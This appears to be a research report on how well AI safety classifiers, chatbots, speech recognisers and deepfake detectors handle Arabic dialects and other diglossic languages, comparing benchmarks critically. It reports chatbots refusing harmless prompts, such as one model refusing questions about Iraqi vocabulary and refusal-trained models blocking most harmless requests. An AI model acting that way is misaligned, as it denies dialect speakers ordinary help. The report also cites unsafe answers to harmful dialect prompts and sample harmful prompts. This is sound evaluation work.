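The Arabic tests are also consistent with a modest effect of dialect. ArFake's drop of three to eight points probably overestimates this effect, because the actors and recordings changed with the dialect. On ArA-DF's dialect track, a good overall score might hide a large effect in one dialect. ArFake has no Iraqi, Sudanese or Libyan speech, so it can't show whether detectors do worse on those dialects.

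### From benchmark scores to detectors in use

A detector trained on a benchmark can do much worse on unfamiliar clips. The Zurich detector without added noise had an EER of 0.04% on development clips like those it had trained on. In the final tests, its EER was 9.34% on the dialect track and 17.32% on the acoustic track. A company that tested it only on the development clips would not have known that it did so much worse on other clips.

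Even a detector with an EER as low as the Zurich team's 1.96% can be wrong about most of the clips it flags when fakes are rare. More than 99% of its flags would be correct if three-quarters of clips were fake, as in the competition, but only about a third would be correct if 1% of clips were fake.

The competition also let the team see all the test clips before settling on their scores. To combine detectors, it rescaled each detector's score *s* for a clip and then took a weighted average:

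z = (s − μ) / σ

S = Σwz / Σw

Here *μ* and *σ* are the average and the spread of that detector's scores over the whole test set, *w* is the weight the team gave the detector, and Σ means summing over all the detectors. A clip's final score *S* therefore depends on the other clips in the test set. A platform that receives clips one at a time would have to take *μ* and *σ* from earlier clips, and the team didn't report how well this works.

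A platform also has to choose a threshold for labelling a video fake. BA-TFD+ ranked ArEnAV videos fairly well, with an AUC of 80%, but missed almost all the fakes at the threshold it used. Resetting the threshold would fix much of that, though one setting may not suit every language. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), which tested detectors on six languages and regional varieties from Asia and the Pacific, warns that score differences between languages can affect a shared threshold. Scores could also differ between dialects.

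Ordinary audio processing can also make genuine speech look synthetic. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for running detectors on many public collections, reports that one pretrained detector averaged 71% accuracy across collections of fake speech but flagged 82% of genuine recordings that speech-enhancement software had cleaned up. Hoang and Le used such software on all their genuine Vietnamese clips, which may have inflated their error rates. A platform would face the same problem, whatever dialect its users spoke, if their phones or calling apps removed background noise with similar methods.

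Voice generators have also improved since the Arabic collections came out. *Habibi* (2026) introduced an open-source generator for Arabic dialects and a test that covers MSA and six dialects, including Iraqi and Algerian. *EZ-Ar-VC* (2026) describes a system that disguises a speaker's voice while preserving the words. Listeners gave it at least 4.6 for intelligibility on Algerian, Palestinian and Yemeni speech and above 4 on most other measures. Its speech stayed just as intelligible when speakers switched languages. The most realistic generator in ArFake averaged 3.72 for realism, though the two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable. A detector that catches the fakes in ArFake might still miss those made with newer generators.

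## Whether labelled dialect data closes the gap in text safety classifiers

The obvious remedy for a shortage of labelled dialect text is to write and label more. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) wrote and labelled 24,051 chatbot prompts in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and five dialects. A classifier trained on the prompts did very well on every variety except Moroccan, although Moroccan had more examples than three of the other dialects. The Moroccan prompts were also harder to classify, so the result doesn't clearly count against the scarcity explanation.

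### Writing prompts in dialect

Zaghouani and colleagues chose two writers for each of seven kinds of harm: self-harm, harming others, harassment, adult content, bullying, hate speech and fraud. The writers worked in four regional teams for six weeks, writing harmful prompts first and then harmless ones. In one harmful Egyptian prompt, a user asks how to make a gas cylinder explode in an uncle's house. In a harmless Moroccan prompt, someone asks whether their sister will be upset that they accidentally cut the clothes she lent them.

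Writers labelled their own prompts and a teammate checked them, so the first label came from someone who knew what the prompt meant. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88 on whether a prompt was safe or harmful and 0.81 on the type of harm. By category, kappa ranged from 0.72 for harassment to 0.89 for adult content. About 11% of the prompts needed discussion or a team leader's decision. One of these asked about pushing a colleague on the stairs or hitting him, which could count as bullying or as harming others.

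The team trained classifiers on 70% of the prompts and tested them on 20%:

| Classifier | Preparation | Safe or harmful, macro-F1 | Kind of harm, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERTv2, an encoder pretrained on Arabic tweets | Tuned on the training prompts | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression on words and letter sequences | Trained on the same prompts | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Multilingual-e5-base, a general encoder | Encoder unchanged, classifier trained on top | 0.87 | 0.78 |
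| Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 14 examples in the prompt | 0.70–0.74 | 0.57–0.69 |

The prompted language models correctly labelled prompts as safe or harmful 81% to 84% of the time. Labelling every prompt harmful would have been correct 80% of the time. But comparing these models with the trained classifiers favours the classifiers, because the same few people wrote the training and test prompts, and a classifier can learn their habits along with the signs of harm. A method that only counts words and letters came within two points of the best score, so safe and harmful prompts must be fairly easy to tell apart by vocabulary.

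Zaghouani and colleagues did not train a classifier on the MSA prompts alone, so we can't tell how much the dialect examples contributed to the 0.95 and how much would have transferred from MSA without them.

### Why Moroccan scored worst

MARBERTv2's scores by variety don't follow the number of examples:

| Variety | Prompts | Subjects of the harmless prompts | Safe or harmful, macro-F1 | Kind of harm, macro-F1 | Kind of harm, accuracy |
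|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11,619 | Self-harm, harming others, harassment | 0.96 | 0.91 | 93% |
| Syrian | 5,190 | The same three and adult content | 0.96 | 0.91 | 90% |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | Self-harm, harming others, harassment | 0.85 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | Adult content | 0.96 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | Adult content | 0.97 | 0.84 | 88% |
| Algerian | 984 | Adult content | 0.95 | 0.80 | 81% |

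Zaghouani and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the Moroccan result. They first attribute it partly to low representation in the training data, but later write that Moroccan had sufficient training data and blame the small amount of North African text in the encoder's pretraining.

The table suggests another reason. All the harmless Palestinian and Algerian prompts are about adult content, and neither dialect has any harmful prompts on that subject. A classifier could label every prompt in those two dialects correctly by passing the ones about adult content and flagging the rest. In Moroccan, it has to tell harmless questions about self-harm from harmful ones.

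This can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier still scored 0.96 on the MSA and Syrian prompts, which mix harmless and harmful questions on the same subjects. Scarcity may matter here after all, since there are 1,535 harmless Syrian prompts and only 652 Moroccan ones. The Syrian team also wrote the MSA and Palestinian prompts, so 77% of the collection is its work. The classifier was therefore trained on far more of that team's phrasing than the Moroccan team's.

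The score of 0.69 for kinds of harm probably understates how well the classifier does on Moroccan. None of the Moroccan prompts are about adult content, and common scoring software gives an absent category an F1 of zero if the classifier predicts it even once. An average of 0.81 over the six categories present would then fall to 0.81 × 6/7, or 0.69, over all seven. The classifier is also 81% accurate on both Moroccan and Algerian, which suggests that Moroccan is no harder.

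Adult content was the easiest category, with 98.6% of prompts classified correctly, and it makes up more than half of the Egyptian prompts. If that rate held in every dialect, accuracy on the other six categories was about 90% in MSA and Egyptian, 88% in Syrian and 84% in Palestinian, and lowest in the two North African dialects, at 81% in Moroccan and 76% in Algerian. Egyptian does better than Moroccan with fewer than half as many examples in those categories, so a shortage of labelled examples can't explain the gap between them.

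Linguistic distance and pretraining are more plausible explanations. Moroccan Arabic has many words from Amazigh (Berber), French and Spanish, so examples in other dialects may help less with it. *ARBERT & MARBERT* (2021) describes pretraining the original MARBERT encoder on a billion randomly chosen tweets with at least three Arabic words. A random sample contains little of any dialect whose speakers rarely tweet, and this one also excluded tweets written entirely in Latin letters.

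A different pretrained model made fewer errors on Moroccan. Alam, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArGuard Shared Task*, describe a competition that reused Zaghouani and colleagues' prompts and added some from AraSafe to the test. Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, tied for first place on safe or harmful with a tuned version of Jais, an Arabic-focused language model with 6.7 billion parameters. The last two columns below follow from the accuracy and flagging rates they published:

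| Variety | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 98.8% | About 1% | About 1% |
| Syrian | 97.7% | About 4% | About 2% |
| Egyptian | 99.8% | 1 of 38 | 0 of 400 |
| Palestinian | 99.1% | 1 of 88 | 2 of 260 |
| Algerian | 97.9% | 3 of 40 | 1 of 153 |
| Moroccan | 93.6% | 20 of 123 | 10 of 346 |

Jais misclassified 30 of the 469 Moroccan prompts, compared with about 61 for MARBERTv2 on what appears to be the same set. MARBERTv2's scores imply that it missed about 45 harmful prompts and flagged about 16 harmless ones, so Jais missed far fewer harmful prompts but flagged at least as many harmless ones. Jais flagged 16% of the harmless Moroccan prompts, four times its rate for harmless Syrian prompts. Its Arabic pretraining may not explain all of the improvement, because Jais is also about 40 times larger than MARBERTv2 and was tuned on about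 60% more prompts.

### Too many harmful examples

Khairallah and Zubiaga added 7,607 harmless MSA prompts to the Jais system's training data. When they left these out, its macro-F1 fell from 0.984 to 0.624. About 80% of the competition's own training prompts were harmful, compared with 49% of its test prompts. Without the added prompts, the system flagged 6,426 of the 7,809 test prompts, although only 3,851 were harmful, so it must have flagged at least 2,575 (65%) of the 3,958 harmless ones.

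A classifier learns how common harm is as well as what harm looks like. Its estimate is roughly:

odds of harm = L × r / (1 − r)

Here *r* is the base rate of harmful prompts in the training data, and *L* is how many times more likely the prompt's wording is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. If the wording is equally likely in both, *L* is 1 and the prompt's score equals *r*. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag the prompt if *r* were 0.8 but pass it if *r* were 0.49.

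A developer who knows the real base rate can correct for this without new data by changing the threshold. Alam and colleagues report that one team, Dynamos, made such a correction and reached a macro-F1 of 0.863.

The imbalance was probably not the only cause of the fall to 0.624, because Khairallah and Zubiaga gave rarer labels more weight during training, which should have offset much of the imbalance. The harmless MSA prompts in the original training data also covered only self-harm, harming others and harassment, so the classifier had seen no ordinary MSA questions on other subjects. AraSafe supplied many of those.

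AraSafe also supplied about 3,000 of the harmless prompts in the test, and apparently none of the harmful ones. Khairallah and Zubiaga removed duplicates, but a classifier could still have learned to treat AraSafe's style as a sign of safety. The 0.984 may therefore overstate performance on harmless questions from a third source.

Labelled data can make a chatbot refuse too much if every example is harmful. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five chatbots only on harmful prompts paired with refusals. Within 30 training steps, all five refused more than 80% of harmless prompts too. When the team added ordinary questions with helpful answers, the best versions refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. A company that collects only harmful dialect examples could therefore end up blocking harmless messages from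 dialect speakers.

### Why standard Arabic seemed hardest

In ArGuard's other test for text prompts, teams had to name the kind of harm. Khairallah and Zubiaga won this too, with a macro-F1 of 0.790, but their system did worst in MSA, where it scored 0.70, compared with 0.88 to 0.95 in the dialects. On bullying, its F1 was 0.46 in MSA and at least 0.81 in every dialect. They conclude that the system confuses similar kinds of harm in MSA but not in dialect.

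Faulty labels are a more likely cause. AraSafe has its own categories, which the organisers converted to match the training data. For example, "Illegal Activities" became bullying, "Explicit Content" became harassment, and "Other Harmful Content" became self-harm. Nothing in the training data would lead a classifier to label a request for help with a crime as bullying.

The competition apparently counted all the AraSafe prompts as MSA. About 476 of the 908 bullying prompts in the test came from AraSafe, and the other 432 or so came from the original collection. Khairallah and Zubiaga's system identified 402 of the 908, about what we would expect if it recognised most of the original bullying prompts and few of the converted AraSafe ones.

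Results without AraSafe's labels support the same conclusion. MARBERTv2 scored 0.91 for kinds of harm in MSA on the original test prompts, one of its best results. In *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026) report that their MARBERT system scored 0.886 on development prompts, all from the original collection, and 0.754 on the final test. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that some conversions were inexact. They say this affected only a small number of test prompts, but it probably affected hundreds for bullying alone.

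### How chatbots answer harmful prompts in dialect

A harmful prompt that a classifier misses does less damage if the chatbot refuses to help. Zaghouani and colleagues gave seven chatbots 500 of their test prompts and used GPT-5.2 to judge the answers. GPT-5.2 rated 4.6% of GPT-4o-mini's answers unsafe, 2.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 0.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 0.2% of Qwen3.6-plus's.

The real rates of unsafe answers may be much higher, since Zaghouani and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 tended to flag too little. A person who relabelled 242 of the answers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them, for a kappa of only 0.44. These figures imply chance agreement of about 60%. Since GPT-5.2 rated just 60 of all 3,500 answers unsafe, chance agreement could be that low only if the person marked roughly a third of the 242 unsafe, or about 80 answers, which is more than GPT-5.2 found in the whole set.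 The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the sample, so we can't calculate a corrected rate.

They also didn't report results by dialect. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, did so with matched prompts, having Gemini 3.5 Flash translate 8,270 harmful MSA prompts into five dialects. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from three Arabic chatbots, averaged over eleven kinds of harm and counting borderline answers as unsafe:

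| Chatbot | MSA | Saudi | Egyptian | Syrian | Lebanese | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.7% | 26.6% | 25.9% |

Safety varied far more between chatbots than between dialects. Karnak was less safe in every dialect than in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), by 3.9 points on average, and Fanar by 1.5 points. ALLaM showed no clear change overall. Fanar and Karnak both did worst in Lebanese, whereas we would expect them to do worst in Moroccan if distance from MSA were the main problem.

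Qwen 3.8, a multilingual model, was much safer overall, but its rate of unsafe answers had a larger relative increase, from 1.3% in MSA to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. Much of the increase came from requests to violate intellectual property, where the rate rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. The effect of dialect must have been much smaller for most other kinds of harm.

The automatic judge agreed with human labels on 85% of 1,440 answers. About 98% of those answers were in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), even when the prompt was in dialect, so the judge rarely had to score dialect text. Any effect of dialect therefore probably arose when the chatbot processed the prompt. But native speakers checked only a sample of the Egyptian translations, and the machine-generated Moroccan Arabic may be closer to MSA than what Moroccans write.

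Writing Arabic in Latin letters (Arabizi) generally affected refusals more than writing Egyptian or Levantine dialect in Arabic script. Before any extra training, three of the five chatbots Zbib and colleagues tested refused fewer than half of the harmful Arabizi prompts, and the other two refused nearly half of the harmless ones. Training on translated Modern Standard Arabic examples raised refusals of harmful Arabizi prompts in all five chatbots, but none reached 90%. These figures don't measure how often the chatbots gave dangerous help, because the automatic judge was only 77.5% accurate on Arabizi and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

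Newer models can also make the opposite error and refuse harmless questions. *Mizan* (2026), a test of language models on Iraqi Arabic, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored perfectly in Modern Standard Arabic but refused questions about Iraqi vocabulary, such as what *khosh* means. The refusal messages cited restrictions on harmful "cyber content".

### What real posts would add

When people are hired to write harmful prompts, far more of the text is harmful than on a real platform, and it contains little of the slang, spelling mistakes and unfinished arguments found there. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how common hateful tweets are by labelling 20,000 Arabic tweets chosen at random from a single day in September 2022, along with similar samples in other languages. At most 2% of the tweets in any sample were hateful.

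They scored tools by average precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over different levels of recall. The best tool for Arabic, Google's Perspective, scored 89.6% on sentences written to test hate speech detectors and 10.2% on the random tweets. It often gave high scores to tweets that were offensive but not hateful. These tools are now old. Perspective's average precision also dropped in English, from 95.1% to 10.1%.

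The Moroccan scores also depend on how common harmful messages are. Of the 356 Moroccan prompts that Khairallah and Zubiaga's system flagged, 94% were harmful. If only 1% of messages were harmful and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 6% of the Moroccan messages it flagged would be harmful, compared with about 20% of the Syrian ones. The false positive rate would probably be lower on real messages, because most of them would be easier to recognise as harmless than harmless questions about self-harm. Measuring the difference would require a random sample of real messages.

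Such a sample should also cover what the written prompts leave out. Zaghouani and colleagues say their collection lacks Gulf, Yemeni, Sudanese, Tunisian and Libyan Arabic, and may not capture spontaneous or code-switched text. Labelled Moroccan comments already exist, including the Offensive Moroccan Comments Dataset, which the software company Typica.ai credits in *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025). Its labels cover only offensive language, but researchers could use it to test the scarcity explanation directly. They could train a classifier on MSA comments alone, add Moroccan comments a few hundred at a time, and test each version on new Moroccan comments. If errors kept falling, the remaining gap would be at least partly due to a shortage of labels. If errors levelled off well above the MSA error rate, better pretraining would probably help more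 than further labelling.

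## Whether the same gap appears in other diglossic languages

Most Arabic dialects are the everyday variety in a diglossic pair and also have little data, so Arabic alone can't show which of the two makes systems fail. Swiss German can help separate them. It was one of Ferguson's four original examples of diglossia, and its speakers live in a rich country that has paid for research on it. Systems should fail on Swiss German about as badly as on Arabic dialects if diglossia is the cause, but do much better if the cause is the shortage of data.

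### Recognising Swiss German

Swiss children learn a dialect at home and, from primary school on, use High German for all writing and for official speech. The dialects have no standard spelling. *Machine Translation of Low-Resource Spoken Dialects* (2017) lists five ways to write the word for "small", including *chlyni*, *chline* and *chlii*.

About five million people speak Swiss German. *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech* (D'Intino and Hutter, 2025) describes four public speech corpora totaling 868 hours. The mainly dialect datasets in *Arab Voices* total about 700 hours, for a language with more than 400 million speakers. Swiss German therefore has roughly 100 times as much recorded dialect per speaker.

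The first two results below come from Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, and D'Intino and Hutter report the rest:

| Recogniser | Swiss German training | Test | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | None added | 5,750 clips from all dialect regions | 28.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 785 hours of television and parliament | The same clips | 25.6% |
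| Whisper large-v3 | None added | 44 hours of regional broadcasts | 21.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 230 hours of regional broadcasts | The same broadcasts | 17.1% |
| XLS-R | Prompted sentences | 34 hours of prompted sentences | 14.0% |
| XLS-R | Prompted sentences | 44 hours of regional broadcasts | 44.4% |

Untuned Whisper large-v3 had an average word error rate of 63% on the eight Arabic dialects in the Casablanca dataset, so resources seem to explain a great deal of the gap. But the Arabic tests require a transcript in dialect, while Swiss researchers have the recogniser write Standard German. The Arabic tests therefore count the formal *kathir* as an error when the speaker says the Lebanese *ktir*, although the Swiss convention would treat the equivalent substitution as correct.

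*SwissGPC v1.0* (2025) scored Standard German and Swiss German transcripts of the same 100 podcast clips. The WER was 30% for Standard German output and 64% for Swiss German output, which the paper attributes mainly to the lack of standard spelling. The second figure is close to Whisper's average on Casablanca. The podcast has only three hosts and the recordings differ from Arabic television, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, much of Swiss German's apparent advantage may come from transcribing it into Standard German rather than dialect.

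Standard German transcripts also cause a scoring problem, because they are really translations and a sentence can have several good ones. "In the north of France" can be *im Norden Frankreichs* or *im Norden von Frankreich*, but WER counts whichever the reference didn't use as an error. Akeret wrote a program to separate such differences from real mistakes, and it attributed 13.8 points of the 25.6% to clips with real mistakes. A manual check of 60 clips showed that the program was too strict, so Akeret lowered the estimate to 8.5 points.

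A safety classifier needs the whole message, so the number of damaged clips matters more for it. The program counted 2,046 of the 5,750 clips (36%) as containing a real mistake. The correction from the manual check lowers that to about 22%. Roughly one short clip in five would still reach the classifier with a mistake, even though this dialect group has excellent resources.

### Why the Swiss scores differ so much

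The results on regional broadcasts are biased in Whisper's favour because D'Intino and Hutter made their reference transcripts by having people correct Whisper large-v3's output. The correctors were told to leave tenses and most punctuation unchanged, and where several wordings were acceptable, the reference usually kept Whisper's. The training and test clips also came mostly from the same stations, and sometimes from the same speakers.

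Akeret argues that the best published scores, between 12% and 17.5%, mostly reflect models that learned a test's conventions. To demonstrate this, Akeret tuned Whisper on the all-dialect test clips themselves, with no other Swiss German, and reached 13.9% on 200 of them. The result is a warning that low scores can arise easily, but training on the test answers would help any model, so it doesn't prove that the other scores are inflated.

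The drop in XLS-R's performance is harder to dismiss. The speakers in its training data read a Standard German sentence on a screen and said it in dialect, usually in a quiet room. Its WER tripled on broadcasts, which had spontaneous speech and background noise. Tuning a medium-sized Whisper model on the same sentences raised its WER on broadcasts from 27.2% to 31.4%. As with Arabic, the kind of recording mattered more than the number of hours. Akeret also found that the model's WER reached 25.6% after 785 hours of training data and stayed there after a further round of training on all 1,367 hours.

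Mistakes also concentrate on the words that distinguish a dialect. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025) checked Whisper large-v3 word by word on other German dialects. Whisper correctly transcribed 86% of the words that the dialect shares with Standard German, but made an error 63% of the time where the dialect uses a different word. Local insults are likely to be among these different words. The average WER can therefore look acceptable even when the recogniser gets the words that matter most for safety classification wrong.

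None of these studies ran a safety classifier on its transcripts. D'Intino and Hutter assumed that their recordings contained nothing offensive, since they came from public broadcasts. Swiss German may have plenty of speech data but little material for training a hate speech classifier.

### Tamil

Tamil also has a literary form for writing and formal speech and a spoken form for everything else. The spoken form varies by region and caste, but *IruMozhi* (2023) describes an unofficial spoken standard that is widely understood in India and based on the speech of educated non-Brahmin city dwellers in central Tamil Nadu. This standard is an obvious variety for developers to collect first, though a system trained on it may work less well for speakers from other castes and for Sri Lankan speakers.

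When two annotators wrote out sentences in spoken Tamil, their versions were much more similar to each other than to the literary text, which the researchers had converted into comparable letters. Individual spelling differences therefore don't explain most of the gap between spoken and literary Tamil. *IruMozhi* calls spoken Tamil undersupported in language technology, and *A Feature Engineering Approach for Literary and Colloquial Tamil Speech Classification* (2024) says the same of speech recognisers.

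Researchers studying offensive Tamil have paid more attention to mixing with English than to the difference between literary and spoken Tamil. In *DravidianCodeMix 2025*, Santhiya, Akshitha and colleagues compared language models on offensive code-mixed text in Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Tulu. Code-mixed comments are closer than literary Tamil to what people post, and they often use Latin letters. But a dataset of only code-mixed text can't show how much worse a classifier does on it than on formal writing.

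*Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) draws on a Center for Democracy and Technology survey of 147 frequent social media users in India and Sri Lanka, and on interviews with 17 moderators, company staff and digital rights advocates. A survey can record users' experiences, but it can't measure a classifier's error rate. Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* reports that Sri Lankan Tamil has fewer resources than other Tamil dialects, partly because the burning of the Jaffna Library destroyed nearly 100,000 Tamil texts. Tamil speakers in both India and Sri Lanka live with diglossia, so comparing the two groups would come close to isolating the effect of resources.

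*Think Outside the Data* (2025) examined moderation in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. It found that developers prepare text with methods designed for English, which work poorly for languages with more complex words. It also criticises platforms for restricting researchers' access to data. Literary Tamil has complex words too, so the English-based methods may explain why moderation works less well in Tamil than in English, but not why it would work less well in spoken Tamil than in literary Tamil.

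### Sinhala

Sinhala, the majority language of Sri Lanka, also has separate literary and spoken forms. Its main resource for detecting offensive language is *SOLD* (Ranasinghe, Anuradha and colleagues, 2022), a set of tweets labelled as offensive or not. *Subasa* (2025), which adapts language models to the task, calls it the largest public dataset of offensive language in Sinhala script. Three annotators judged each tweet in *SOLD*, and the majority decided its label. They also marked the words that made a tweet offensive, so researchers can check whether a classifier is reacting to those words.

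The dataset leaves out every tweet in Latin letters or mixed scripts, so a classifier trained only on it would have no examples of romanised Sinhala, the counterpart of Arabizi.

The main difference from Switzerland is money. Ranasinghe and colleagues thank four volunteers who labelled tweets in their free time. Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, funded D'Intino and Hutter, and an industrial partner supplied them with recordings from 39 stations. But a labelled set of tweets and a speech corpus serve different purposes, so comparing the results can't show how much the money mattered.

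### Bengali dialects

Bengali has the most recent work on safety in regional dialects, and some of its dialects are much further from the standard than others. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) describes the Chittagong dialect as only partly intelligible to speakers of Standard Bengali, while Barisal usually becomes intelligible to them after a few exposures. Before any tuning, models did best on Rangpur, the closest of the five dialects to the standard in vocabulary. Linguistic distance could explain this result, but models may also have seen more text that resembles Rangpur.

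*BIDWESH* (Fayaz, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful dataset for testing how dialect affects hate speech detection. Six native speakers translated 3,061 social media comments from Standard Bengali into the Chittagong, Noakhali and Barishal dialects, producing 9,183 items, about half of them hateful. The word for "our", for example, is *amader* in Standard Bengali, *arar* in Chittagong, *ango* in Noakhali and *mogo* in Barishal.

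Because each comment exists in all four varieties, researchers could train a classifier on the standard comments and see how many it misjudges in each translation. Fayaz and colleagues published the data but did not test a classifier. The translators also removed emojis and fragments of English, so the comments are tidier than real ones.

Two other Bengali resources can't show whether the gap exists. *BanglaDial-Abuse* (Sifat, 2026) provides 1,000 artificial sentences, 250 each in Standard Bengali and three dialects. Every sentence is abusive, so the set can test whether a program recognises the dialect but not whether it recognises abuse. *Vulgar Remarks Detection in Chittagonian Dialect of Bangla* (Mahmud, Ptaszynski and Masui, 2023) reported an accuracy of 0.91, but a score for one dialect can't reveal a gap between that dialect and the standard.

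Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, did compare the two. They collected 2,366 prompts and trained a small filter on sequences of letters and words to stop harmful prompts before they reach a chatbot. The counts below follow from the rates they published for the filter combined with TigerLLM-1B, a small Bengali chatbot:

| Form of Bengali | Harmful prompts not refused | Harmless prompts refused |
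|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 of 41 | 10 of 30 |
| Standard, in Latin letters | 3 of 41 | 8 of 30 |
| Standard, with misspellings | 4 of 41 | 13 of 30 |
| Standard, mixed with English | 3 of 23 | 6 of 17 |
| Regional dialect | 3 of 42 | 17 of 28 |

The system refused 61% of the harmless dialect prompts and 33% of the harmless standard ones, but it missed about the same share of harmful prompts in both. Jais also raised many false alarms on Moroccan Arabic. In Bengali, the numbers are so small that chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one test in 20.

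The prompts also differed in more than dialect. Hassan and Hossain took the dialect prompts from Fayaz and colleagues' social media comments and most of the others from safety tests for chatbots. A filter may be more likely to flag a harmless remark from an online argument than a harmless question, whatever the dialect. The good result for Latin letters is also doubtful because a program converted those prompts by fixed rules, and people's own romanised spelling varies much more. Hassan and Hossain also gave the filter each prompt's form of Bengali, which a platform would have to guess.

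Colloquial language isn't always the harder case. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) found that 18 language models gave more unsafe answers to requests in formal Bengali than in colloquial Bengali, but the two sets of requests also differed in the user's stated purpose. They call Bengali diglossic in the sense that people change style with the situation. This sense is looser than Ferguson's and doesn't cover the regional dialects.

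Islam and colleagues also ran two safety classifiers on the answers. Agreement with the study's main judge, a language model, was substantial for gpt-oss-safeguard (a kappa of 0.67) but almost at chance for Llama Guard 4 (0.01). Thresholds can explain at most part of this difference. Islam and colleagues cite them as the cause because Llama Guard flagged only 15% of answers while the judge rated 54% at least partly unsafe, but if Llama Guard had simply flagged the worst of that 54%, kappa would have been about 0.27. More than a third of the prompts were in English, so the overall figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from Bengali.

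### Diglossia or resources

The comparison modestly favours scarce resources over diglossia as the explanation for the gap, mainly in speech recognition. A recogniser can turn Swiss German, which is used in a diglossic setting, into usable Standard German text when it has enough suitable training material. Safety filters perform poorly in several African languages, which suggests that scarce resources can also cause problems without diglossia in Ferguson's sense.

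But Swiss funding hasn't solved every problem that diglossia creates. The dialects still have no agreed spelling, and speech recognisers do worst on dialect words that Standard German lacks. Transcribing dialect speech into Standard German avoids the spelling problem, but a platform that took the same approach with Arabic would depend on the recogniser to translate each insult correctly.

For text classifiers, the evidence isn't enough to separate the two causes. The Tamil and Sinhala collections don't compare formal and everyday versions of the same message, and Fayaz and colleagues' Bengali collection does but has no results yet. The evidence on deepfake detection is no clearer, because the Swiss German collections contain genuine speech, the Sinhala and Bengali ones contain text, and SEA-Spoof doesn't report separate results for literary and spoken Tamil.

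A matched test would measure the gap between standard and dialect within each language, then compare those gaps at equal levels of resources. *STT4SG-350* (2023) provides part of the design, with roughly the same amount of speech from every Swiss dialect region and a test set that contains the same sentences in every dialect. Researchers could record the same speakers saying those sentences in Standard German, and make an equivalent set for an Arabic dialect and Modern Standard Arabic. They could then train on 10, 50 and 200 hours of each dialect.

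Suppose the Swiss German gap were 25 points with 10 hours of training data and 5 points with 200, and the Arabic gap followed the same curve. Differences in resources would then explain nearly all of the difference between the two languages today. If the Arabic gap stopped shrinking at 15 points, something else would be responsible for the remainder, such as a greater distance between dialect and standard. Adding a language that isn't diglossic, such as Persian, would show how large a gap arises without diglossia.

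The model would also need equal earlier training in both languages, which rules out Whisper. It sometimes transcribes title music as the credit line of a Swiss subtitling company, so it has probably already trained on Swiss television. Researchers would also need to use the same kind of recording and the same transcription rule for both languages, and preferably score exact wording and meaning separately. Extending the test to safety would require native speakers to write equivalent harmful and harmless messages in each variety, in the same proportions, and researchers to apply one threshold to all of them.

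## Which errors dialect speakers suffer on real platforms

In an experiment, researchers can count every mistake because they know which messages are harmful and which recordings are fake. On a platform, nobody knows the right answer for most posts, and the mistakes that are discovered are mainly the ones people complain about. A platform can remove a harmless post, leave a harmful one up, or fail to determine whether a disputed recording is real.

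Each failure needs a different remedy. A platform that wrongly removes posts needs a higher threshold for removal, a narrower rule or an appeal to someone who reads the dialect. If harmful posts stay up, it may need a lower threshold, local lists of slurs or better ways for users to report those posts. When analysts can't judge a recording, a copy of the original file may help more than a better detector.

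### How one classifier makes both errors

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts are harmful, and a platform is choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 100 (50%) | 160 (80%) |
| Harmful posts missed | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 98 (1%) | 588 (6%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 51% | 21% |

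The lower threshold catches 60 more harmful posts but also flags 490 more harmless ones, or about eight for each extra harmful post caught. That trade-off may be acceptable for stopping death threats but not mild insults.

Moving the threshold can't make up for a classifier that is bad at telling harmful posts from harmless ones in a dialect. At the higher threshold, such a classifier might catch only 60 of the 200 harmful posts and flag 3% of the harmless ones, or 294. Speakers of that dialect would then suffer more of both errors, and moving the threshold would reduce one only by increasing the other.

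Complaints of censorship and of neglect can therefore both be right. A press freedom activist in Baghdad made both complaints in an Associated Press story that Dawn published, saying that Facebook banned journalists who exposed human rights abuses while its efforts to limit militias' influence weren't working.

### Wrongful removals in Arabic

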